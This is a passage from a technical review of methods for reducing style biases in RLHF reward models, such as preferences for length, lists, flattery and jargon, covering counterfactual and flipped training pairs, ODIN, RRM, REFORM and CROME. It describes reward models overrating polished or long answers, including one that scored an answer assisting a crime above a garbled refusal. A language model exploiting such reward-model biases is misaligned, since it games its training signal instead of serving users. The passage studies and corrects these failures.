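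Only the changes in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The interval for structure runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points. These intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate sets of pairs, when both came from the same set. Still, each feature had fewer than 100 usable pairs, and the smaller changes could be noise.

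### Why formatting got worse

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The reward models' skew had matched the human rate for structure and was already below it for flattery, so reducing it further moved it away from the human rate.

The numbers for structure fit this account well. If the skew began exactly at the human rate, the 12.6% of pairs with disagreements must have split evenly, with 6.3% in each direction. After training, the reward models wrongly favoured lists on about 3.7% of pairs and wrongly disfavoured them on about 13.7%, more than double the starting figure. Nothing in the flipped pairs stops the correction at the human rate, and the 250 ordinary pairs were evidently too few to prevent it from going too far.

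The labels on the flipped pairs may all have been correct, because a reward model can fit correct labels by penalising lists. Checking the human rate first and leaving structure alone would have prevented this. Based on what these researchers paid their readers, that check costs about $300 per feature.

Flipped pairs may still be able to fix a formatting bias. The two versions in a test pair are meant to have the same content, so the test measures whether a reward model's preference for lists matches people's. It doesn't measure whether a list can make a wrong answer beat a right one, which is what RM-Bench Hard tests and what a developer has most reason to fear. A reward model could match people perfectly on lists in equally good answers and still let a list outweigh an arithmetic error. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report RM-Bench scores, so it's unclear whether the ten-point fall in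 skew led to better verdicts on wrong answers with attractive formatting.

The test itself may also be flawed. People preferred the structured version about 90% of the time, far above the 65.5% win rate of lists in the Skywork data. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the only difference. However, their appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for turning structured answers back into plain ones. This is most likely a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that text, both versions in the structure test could have contained lists.

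Reward models can also overcorrect for length without deliberate training on length-flipped pairs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) produced three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one of 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. Several of the newest models preferred it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

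This is a more serious failure than disagreeing with people about lists, because a correct answer loses. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote the padded versions, and any mistake it introduced would look like a penalty for length. Fein and colleagues closed most of the gap by removing the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates padded from concise answers, which suggests that much of the effect is due to length.

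### Finding the biases before injecting them

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, and one turned out not to need correcting. Work by He and colleagues instead uses experiments to find which features raise a reward model's scores. Their system, RewardExplainer, is a small language model that reads a prompt and two scored answers and writes short guesses about why one scored higher, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

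To test each guess, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores the results. The guess counts as confirmed if the score rises in the first case and falls in the second. He and colleagues used the confirmed and failed guesses as preference pairs to train the explainer further. On FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the best version of the explainer had 48.4% of its guesses confirmed, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o asked directly.

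To find biases, they ran the explainer on 50 preference pairs per reward model. They kept a confirmed behaviour only if the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair, and GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the candidates. For RM-Mistral-7B this left six:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
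- forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

These six do not include lists or headings, although a broader survey of the same reward model found that it favours them. The requirement that the reward model disagree with people may explain this, since a style that people favour as much as the model does will rarely cause a disagreement. The requirement is therefore a rough safeguard against the mistake made with structure. It also means that the pairs built for RM-Mistral-7B did not target formatting.

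For each bias, He and colleagues drew 500 pairs from the Skywork collection and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answers to display the bias. A separate call to GPT-4o then checked that the chosen answer was still better and free of the bias. After this check and a limit on length, 811 pairs remained for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, 775 for RM-Mistral-7B (about a quarter of the 3,000 drawn) and 528 for a small Skywork model. The check may have removed some of the pairs in which flattery was most persuasive, because GPT-4o was one of three judges that preferred flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

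The researchers mixed the flipped pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary data alone, a comparison that Bharadwaj and colleagues did not make.

They tested the results on three benchmarks. RewardHackBench, from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), pairs good answers with answers that contain one deliberately added flaw. JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases, including a formatting bias labelled "beauty". JudgeBench tests general judging ability.

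| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | Half flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
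| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, training on ordinary pairs alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in all three reward models. Most of that gain came from off-topic pairs, in which an answer addresses a different question from the one asked. For RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data fixed a net 58 of the 967 test pairs, and 50 of those were off-topic. The off-topic test pairs come from LLMBar. If the ordinary training pairs came from the Skywork collection, as the flipped ones did, some of them were OffsetBias pairs made by LLMBar's method, so the control itself included a small amount of flipped data.

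The flipped pairs helped more clearly on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points over ordinary data for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model gained almost nothing from them on either benchmark. It began with the highest scores, and its developers had already curated its data at large scale.

The side effects were small. On RewardHackBench's category for polished writing that hides a flaw, the flipped pairs did no better than ordinary data for any of the three reward models. The Skywork model fell from 79.5% to 77.1% on the category for answers that tell users what they want to hear, but ordinary data alone lowered it further, to 76.2%. RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points on JudgeBench.

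These results don't establish what happened to formatting bias. The larger part of RewardHackBench covers law and compliance, and its good and bad answers match in length and structure, so a reward model can't err there by preferring a list. JudgeBiasBench tests formatting, but He and colleagues report only its average over all 12 biases. Zhou and colleagues trained judges and reward models on similar pairs, with biases injected into the rejected answers, and also report less bias with general ability largely intact.

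### Searching for a reward model's own failures

REFORM, the method of Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, skips the description of biases altogether and searches directly for answers that the reward model scores wrongly. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts with a language model trained on reversed preference labels, written $\pi^-$, which tends to write bad answers. At each step the search considers the five most likely next tokens and picks the token $t$ that maximises

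$$r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

$r$ is the reward model's score for the answer so far, $y_{<i}$ is the text already written, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. The result should be a bad answer in whatever style the reward model overrates. The opposite search starts from a normally trained language model and looks for good answers with low scores.

One answer from the mirror-image search refuses to help with a cyberattack on a bank, but in garbled spelling with capitals scattered through the words. It scored −1.21, while an answer explaining how to cause a market panic scored 2.08. In this search, the reward model's scores depended more on whether the text was tidy than on whether the answer assisted a crime.

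Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, reasoning that these most influence what it learns. They kept only the results that reversed the model's ranking, which enlarged each of two safety datasets by about 10%. They then trained new reward models from scratch on the enlarged datasets and tested them by making the good answers in test pairs wordier, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling the harmful words in them. On average, the new models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary reward models or those trained with RRM, whose augmented datasets were about seven times as large. Capitalisation was a slight exception, which is odd given what the search turns up. None of the four changes involved lists or headings.

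The new reward models were slightly less accurate on unaltered pairs. Accuracy fell from 68.75% to 67.01% on one dataset and from 63.28% to 62.69% on the other, which is nine and three more mistakes, respectively, on 512 test pairs each. Language models trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, with small, mixed changes in the variety of their answers.

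The reward model had to be trained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang took a finished reward model and trained it further on the failure pairs alone, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, close to chance. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal representation raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained finished reward models on flipped pairs with few or no ordinary ones, and their RewardBench scores held up. They used at most 1,000 flipped pairs per feature, while REFORM produced about 7,400 for the dataset where accuracy collapsed. REFORM's pairs were also harder, because it keeps only those the reward model ranks wrongly, so each one initially has a strong effect on the scores. The reward models presumably already ranked many of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs correctly, and those have much less effect. Selecting the hardest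 flipped pairs probably makes each one more effective, but it also makes it more important to train on ordinary data at the same time.

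## What happens when length and content are varied one at a time?

Kim and colleagues ran the fullest test of varying an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, and of varying its content while keeping its length fixed. Training on their pairs removed a reward model's strong preference for long answers but left it about as accurate as guessing on most tests. Yet a language model trained with that reward model wrote answers that were about half as long as before and won somewhat more often. These results seem hard to reconcile, but the way the researchers built and labelled the pairs explains part of the discrepancy.

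### Building 412,286 training pairs

The researchers started with about 699,000 labelled pairs from seven sources. They kept pairs in which the labelled winner was longer than the loser by at least one of five length bins, dropped the most extreme mismatches, and sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 19 rewrites per pair, roughly 945,000 in all. Half were meant to match the rival answer's length without changing the content, for instance by adding or cutting filler. The other half were meant to change the content but keep the length, for instance by dropping details or replacing facts.

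To diagnose length bias, the researchers ranked each original pair with a reference reward model instead of using the dataset's labels. They then replaced one answer with a version rewritten to match the other's length and checked whether the ranking reversed, which they call a preference flip. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip. Of the 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47.4%) were biased by this measure. Flip rates clustered near zero and near one, so a slightly different threshold would probably have changed this result little.

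The training data combined the 198,778 rewrites that had caused a flip, all from the flagged pairs, with 213,699 comparisons between an answer and a degraded version of the same length. Removing duplicates left 412,286 training pairs.

The arithmetic example shows how the labels arise. The scores here are invented.

| Answer to "What is 17 × 6?" | Length | Result | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
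| A, the original long answer | Long | 108 | 2.0 |
| B, the original short answer | Short | 102 | 1.5 |
| A′, which is A cut to B's length | Short | 108 | 1.1 |
| A″, which is A with a further error | Long | 118 | not needed |

The reference model first ranks A above B, but it ranks B higher once A's padding is removed. Kim and colleagues conclude that A first ranked higher because of its length, and they add B over A′ to the training data. They also add A over A″, which trains the reward model to score an answer lower when its content gets worse. Together the two labels imply the ranking A″ < A′ = A < B.

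Now suppose that A had the correct 102 and B the wrong 108. A reference model that couldn't check arithmetic might produce the same scores, and the procedure would then label the wrong answer as the winner, because no step checks the answers with a person or against a solution. The dataset's own label had favoured A, because the researchers sampled only pairs whose longer answer had won. So whenever the reference model agreed with that label, the new label favours the answer that the annotators rejected. Some annotators were surely swayed by length, but if they picked the better answer more often than not, a good many of the 198,778 flipped labels are wrong.

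The quality of these labels depends on how well the reference model ranks two answers of equal length, and its rankings may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues say they used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model that they elsewhere describe as an unaligned base model with no fine-tuning. Such a model has no trained scoring layer, so if they used it in that state, its rankings would carry almost no information about quality.

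The degraded answers are a sounder source of labels, apart from the "elaborated" ones that may really be improvements.

### Accuracy at the level of guessing

The baseline was an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. The researchers retrained it on the new pairs twice, once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also trained OpenLLaMA-3B itself on the pairs and made their own version of ODIN, a competing method that gives length a separate score. The last column of the table uses Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred an answer at least two length bins shorter than the other answer.

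| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | Shorter answer preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| Baseline, all weights retrained | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Baseline, LoRA | 73.2% | 49.6% | 33.2% | 42.7% | 49.7% | 24.8% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, trained on the pairs | 46.6% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
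| ODIN | 49.9% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 46.3% |

In Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the baseline picked the longer one three quarters of the time, and full retraining removed that preference. But the retrained model scored 49.3%, about what a coin toss would score. A reward model that ignored length and had some ability to judge quality should score clearly above 50%, and a rule of always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, so we can't tell what the model lost there.

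RewardBench gives the same impression. Kim and colleagues describe the retrained model's results as more balanced across categories, and they are, but all four are within three points of chance. On the 358 Chat comparisons, random guessing would score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times in twenty. The baseline had been well above chance on Chat and well below it on Safety, probably because good chat answers tend to be long and good refusals short. Both differences disappeared after retraining, which suggests that the baseline had mostly been measuring length.

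The only sign of better judgement comes from RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark where guessing scores 25%. On its factuality questions, the retrained model rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. Removing the length preference doesn't seem to explain this, since ODIN scored only 30.1%. The degraded answers, many of which contain swapped facts, are a likelier cause. But maths fell from 35.0% to 24.4%, and scores also fell on following precise instructions and staying relevant. The published average rises from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the baseline figure is apparently a mistake. The five scores printed beside it average 29.3%, which would make the overall change a small loss. The researchers left out the Ties section, saying that ties involve no clear preference, although it would have been the most informative section here.

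So the length preference disappeared, but there was no clear evidence that the model became better at judging content in general. The LoRA result helps to explain why. Both kinds of training pair, B with A′ and A with A″, match in length, so all 412,286 are content pairs in this report's terms. In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, training only on such pairs would leave an existing length bonus unchanged, and with LoRA it barely changed, at 24.8% against 24.9%.

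Full retraining probably removed the bonus by overwriting much of what the baseline had learnt, since it made up to three passes over the constructed pairs with no ordinary pairs mixed in. This looks like the collapse that Pathmanathan and Huang saw after training on failure pairs alone, though this one started from a much lower point. The model trained directly from OpenLLaMA-3B had no length preference from earlier reward training to lose, and none of its training pairs could have taught it one.

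Kim and colleagues had several versions of A′ for every pair, but in training they compared the ones they kept with the rival answer B, never with A. Training on A and A′ as a tie would have targeted the effect of length directly.

### A better assistant from a reward model near chance

They then used the reward models to train language models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language models all started from OpenLLaMA-3B after supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. The win rates are against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs.

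| Language model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| PPO, baseline reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| PPO, retrained baseline | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |
| PPO, OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the pairs | 36.06% | 30.69% | 1,072 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues swap the names of the two models trained with their pairs, so it is unclear which did slightly better, but both clearly beat the baseline. The length-controlled rate nearly doubled. Most of that jump comes from the statistical correction for length, since the raw rate rose by only 4.1 points. A small raw gain with answers half as long is still a real achievement if the judge tends to favour long ones.

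The ordering held against stronger opponents. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled rate was 7.1% with the baseline reward model and 12.5% with the retrained one, while the raw rates were 8.4% and 9.4%, with overlap between individual runs. (The appendix calls these Llama models judges. Win rates that drop from 28% to 8% or less fit a change of opponent better.)

A reward model that does no better than guessing on RewardBench could produce this result partly because the two tests involve different answers. RewardBench compares texts from many sources, some of them hard to tell apart, whereas PPO needs a reward model to rank the attempts of one weak language model. Here the reward model and the language model also shared a base model, which mattered a great deal in the reinforcement learning tests of Malik and colleagues.

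A more mundane possibility is that the language model learnt to end its answers. AlpacaEval normally counts length in characters, and 2,061 characters is roughly 500 tokens, close to the 512-token limit on the fine-tuning examples. Many answers may have run on until something cut them off. This is plausible because the researchers padded short examples with the same marker that ends an answer. The standard software they used leaves padding out of the loss, so the model may never have learnt to produce that marker during fine-tuning. A reward model that scored rambling answers even slightly lower could then raise the win rate considerably without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

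The lengths support this reading. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on length would have given the language model little reason to shorten its answers. The answers shrank by almost half, so the retrained model presumably gave higher scores to something that shorter answers had. A control could settle this, for example PPO with a simple penalty per token, or the original model with its answers trimmed where they start to repeat. Kim and colleagues report neither. The ODIN row shows that brevity alone doesn't guarantee a good win rate, but that comparison also has problems.

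### Giving length its own score

ODIN removes the length preference without any new pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During training the two are added together and have to predict the preference label, while extra terms pull them apart:

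$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^\top|$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The second term drives the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. The last term keeps the heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

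On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, this took the correlation with length to −0.03 and lowered accuracy on held-out pairs only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues also ran the two-sided test that is missing from the later work:

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred by people | Shorter answer preferred by people | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |

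ODIN lost 4.4 points on one side and gained 6.1 on the other. The average is well above chance and barely changed, so the reward model judges content about as well as before. A gap of 37 points remains despite the near-zero correlation between score and length, probably because ODIN penalizes correlation across all the prompts in a batch, while accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. Scores can rise with length within each prompt and still show no trend across the batch.

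Chen and colleagues compared language models whose answers had similar average lengths, so they did not have to rely on a statistical correction. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison and preferred the ODIN-trained models at all three lengths tested.

That seems inconsistent with the 12.19% in the later study. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B to make the comparison fair, but they trained its language model with different reinforcement learning software from the others. They also give two values for the learning rate, which differ by a factor of ten, and two for the maximum answer length, 128 and 1,024 tokens. The gap between 12% and 37% may therefore be due as much to the training settings as to the reward models.

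### The same answer under two prompts

Another way to separate length from content is to keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, started from the observation that reward models make little use of the prompt. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-rated dialogues, and then replaced every test prompt with an unrelated one. The models still scored the same answer higher in 85% to 90% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed.

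Their remedy turns each ordinary pair, with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, into two new comparisons:

- The winner should score higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a length limit that the answer breaks.
- The loser should score higher under a prompt with a length limit that it meets than under the original prompt.

A 60-word explanation of 17 × 6, for instance, should score lower when the user has asked for at most ten words. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one with the roles exchanged, so that two prompts compete over one answer:

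$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x^{\text{broken}},y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(x^{\text{met}},y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This method doesn't require rewriting answers, so there is no risk of changing their content that way, and a word count is enough to check the label. Both sides contain the identical answer, which makes the control tighter than Kim and colleagues' own, although they group this method with "randomized or loosely controlled response pairs".

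Both comparisons are necessary. A reward model trained on only the first can learn that any length limit in a prompt lowers the score, and one trained on only the second can learn that any limit raises it. When Cai and colleagues trained on one type of comparison at a time, accuracy stayed near or below that of the ordinary reward model.

They tested the full method on a balanced set, for which GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once to make the better answer longer and once to make it shorter. Always choosing the longer answer, or always the shorter, would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and models trained with the full method 70% to 73%. Unlike Kim and colleagues' result, this improvement can't come only from losing a length preference.

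The size of the gain is surprising, though, because the added comparisons contain no information about which answer is better. The two sides of each comparison have the same length and content, so both cancel out. The benefit has to come indirectly, perhaps because a network that must learn to use the length limits in the prompt also learns to use the question. Weak baselines may also explain some of the gain. On the original test pairs, three of the six ordinary reward models scored below 59.8%, the accuracy of always picking the longer answer, while the ordinary Vicuna-7B model of Chen and colleagues reached 70.1% on its own split of OpenAssistant.

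The gains carried over to PPO. With reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained language model was compared with the instruction-tuned model it started from. Its win rate was 40.3% with the ordinary reward model, 45.0% with ODIN and 49.3% with the new one, so even the best result is no clear improvement on the starting point. Average length was 597, 336 and 277, respectively. The largest reward models in the study had 8 billion parameters, more than twice the size of OpenLLaMA-3B but still small.

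The aims also differ. Cai and colleagues want the reward model to respond to length when the user has asked for it, whereas Kim and colleagues want a score that length doesn't affect at all. Several other researchers doubt that complete neutrality is right. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier fixes lost accuracy because they neglected the legitimate influence of length, which varies with the question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Fein and colleagues ask only that verbosity alone never make a wrong answer beat a right one. Testing a reward model against that standard requires pairs with known right and wrong answers, each at several lengths, because an average score near 50% on pairs where the preferred answer is shorter can't show whether the model meets it.

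## Can the pairs be built without naming the styles in advance?

The pairs can be built without naming the styles in advance, to some extent. For most of the pairs described so far, a researcher decides that a style such as length or jargon is the problem, and a language model adds or removes it. These pairs don't cover styles that nobody thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* finds that methods aimed at a named style can be competitive when developers know the bias in advance, but notes that developers usually don't know which features a reward model exploits.

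Two methods build pairs without naming the styles in advance. RRM pairs each prompt with answers taken from other prompts. CROME uses a language model to identify what makes an answer to the prompt good, changes those properties one at a time, and adds pairs of irrelevant answers labelled as ties. Both methods improve accuracy on benchmarks, but much of the improvement comes from better judgement of relevance and safety. When both answers are on topic, the evidence on how well the methods handle style is mixed.

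### Answers borrowed from other prompts

RRM needs no rewriting. Liu and colleagues take an ordinary preference pair and add the answers from two other pairs, chosen at random. The first prompt then has six candidate answers, two of its own and four borrowed. Six answers make fifteen pairs, and three rules supply the labels:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands (1 pair).
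- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it lost its original comparison (8 pairs).
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and one pair of answers is borrowed from another prompt, "What is the capital of Australia?" In the borrowed pair, the formatted answer names Canberra and the plain one names Sydney. A plain, wrong answer to the multiplication question, 108, ranks above the formatted Canberra answer because it at least addresses the prompt. The Canberra and Sydney answers tie because neither does.

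This balances styles that nobody has named because each chosen answer now loses almost as often as it wins. It wins its original comparison and four more against borrowed answers, and it loses four times when other prompts borrow it. If a stock opening phrase appears only in chosen answers, the answers containing it win all of their original comparisons but only five out of nine, or 56%, in the enlarged data. The same is true of an emoji, a heading or any other habit. Whether an answer fits its prompt now predicts the label much better than the phrase does.

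Liu and colleagues state a stronger result, that training on the enlarged data leaves no causal arrow from such artifacts to the label. Their proof relies on the new pairs, but the training set still contains the original, imbalanced pairs. In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, every answer wins and loses equally often in the new decided pairs, so these pairs, like ties, reduce the style weight without bringing it to zero.

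The filtering step probably adds a stronger correction. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about 35% of the tested pairs survived. When only one answer is on topic, a pair survives only if the off-topic answer scored fairly close to the other or beat it, presumably with help from its style. These are flipped pairs for whatever style the reward model overrates. The lengths fit this explanation. In the original data, about 60% of chosen answers were the longer ones, while in the enlarged data the chosen answers were shorter on average.

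### What RRM gains

Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise reward model from Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard rose most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, and Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. Most of Chat Hard tests whether a reward model can detect that an answer addresses a different request, and RRM's pairs train that skill directly.

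Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6% with RRM. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, but that would better explain a lack of improvement than a drop. The tie labels may be partly responsible. When a right and a wrong answer to a maths question both appear under a different prompt, RRM labels them equal, even though an answer such as "7 × 6 is 48" is wrong whatever the prompt. The drop did not recur when Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on other data, so both explanations are uncertain.

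Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with safety. An unsafe answer that lost its original comparison can be labeled the winner over a borrowed answer, and a safe and an unsafe answer can be labeled a tie. They suggest filtering such pairs with a separate safety model but did not test this.

They also used the reward models to choose among sampled answers and to train language models with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and length is in characters.

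| Use | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

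The raw win rate rose along with the length-controlled one, even though the answers became much shorter. Removing the ties lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than a point and raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of ten, from 8.31 to 8.44. The pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one therefore seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

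A test with planted styles gives the most direct evidence that RRM can handle a style its builder never named. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers, then trained an RRM and an ordinary reward model on the data. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a language model's sampled answers and had each reward model pick the best. RRM's picks contained the phrase less often than the ordinary model's did. A second test, which planted bold type and an emoji in the training data and the emoji in the samples, gave the same result. All the sampled answers were written for the prompt they were judged on, so the correction also worked in comparisons between on-topic answers.

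### Asking a language model what matters

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts the two methods by saying that RRM weakens the influence of spurious attributes and CROME strengthens that of causal ones. RRM's decided pairs teach only that an answer should be on topic. Srivastava and colleagues wanted CROME to teach finer distinctions as well, and used a language model, which they call the oracle, to supply them. In the main experiments it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works through each preference pair in steps:

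1. It reads the prompt and both answers and lists five attributes that an answer to this prompt should have.
2. For each attribute, it lists five concrete things that would raise or lower it.
3. It rewrites the rejected answer five times, improving one attribute each time, and the chosen answer five times, spoiling one attribute each time.

The researchers label an improved version of an answer as better than the original and a spoiled version as worse. These are content pairs, provided the rewriting doesn't change the style. To make the tie pairs, they take two original or rewritten answers to the same prompt and place both under an unrelated prompt.

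In the global-warming example, where the user asked for a table, the oracle listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It reduced accuracy by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", reduced completeness by emptying the table's description column, and broke the format by turning the table into prose.

The last of these edits shows that even if nobody names a style in advance, the oracle may list one as a good quality in an answer. That is right when the user asked for a table. It is more debatable for a question about which network layer a protocol runs at, where two oracles listed conciseness as something an answer needs.

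The reward model then trains on everything together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original, content}} \log\sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \Big(-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_{wl}$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, $\Delta_{12}$ is the score gap between two tied answers, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight of the ties. The first sum is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Each term of the second is smallest when the two scores are equal. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$. That would reward unequal scores, so it is evidently a slip.)

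In the first version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues prove a result about why the content pairs might work without a list of styles. They assume that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends only on the $k$ causal attributes and their combinations in twos, and that a rewrite flips one causal attribute and nothing else. A regression that favours small weights then recovers the true reward from $m$ such pairs, with an error that depends on the number of styles $\ell$ only through

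$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}.$$

With five causal attributes, going from ten possible styles to ten thousand would require about 3.4 times as many pairs to keep this term the same. In the idealised setting, allowing for many more unknown styles therefore requires relatively few extra pairs.

The main weakness of the result is the assumption that rewriting changes only the intended attribute. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute also changes some styles, as when a more complete answer is longer. The regression also starts without a style bonus, while CROME's reward model keeps training on the ordinary pairs that create one. As in the linear model, content pairs do little to remove an existing bonus directly, and CROME relies on its ties for that.

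### Why an unrelated prompt isolates style

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(y)$$

The term $q$ measures how well answer $y$ serves prompt $x$, and $g$ is the part of the answer's score that doesn't depend on the prompt. Under an unrelated prompt $x'$, both answers are equally useless, so $q(x',y_1) = q(x',y_2)$ and the scores differ by $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$. Training the model to score the two answers equally pushes this difference to zero. If the score really is the sum of $q$ and $g$, the difference in $g$ also disappears under prompts where the answers are relevant.

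One of the paper's examples pairs a question about programming two serial-cable standards, RS232 and RS485, with two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy. One answer lists the themes more fully, but neither helps the programmer, so the pair can safely be labeled a tie. Nobody had to rewrite an answer while preserving its meaning, a step that often introduces errors into constructed ties.

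These ties can also reduce biases that the content pairs introduce. If the oracle's improved answers tend to be longer or more neatly punctuated, the content pairs train the reward model to give those traits higher scores. Placing an original answer and its improved version under an unrelated prompt and labeling them a tie counteracts this effect.

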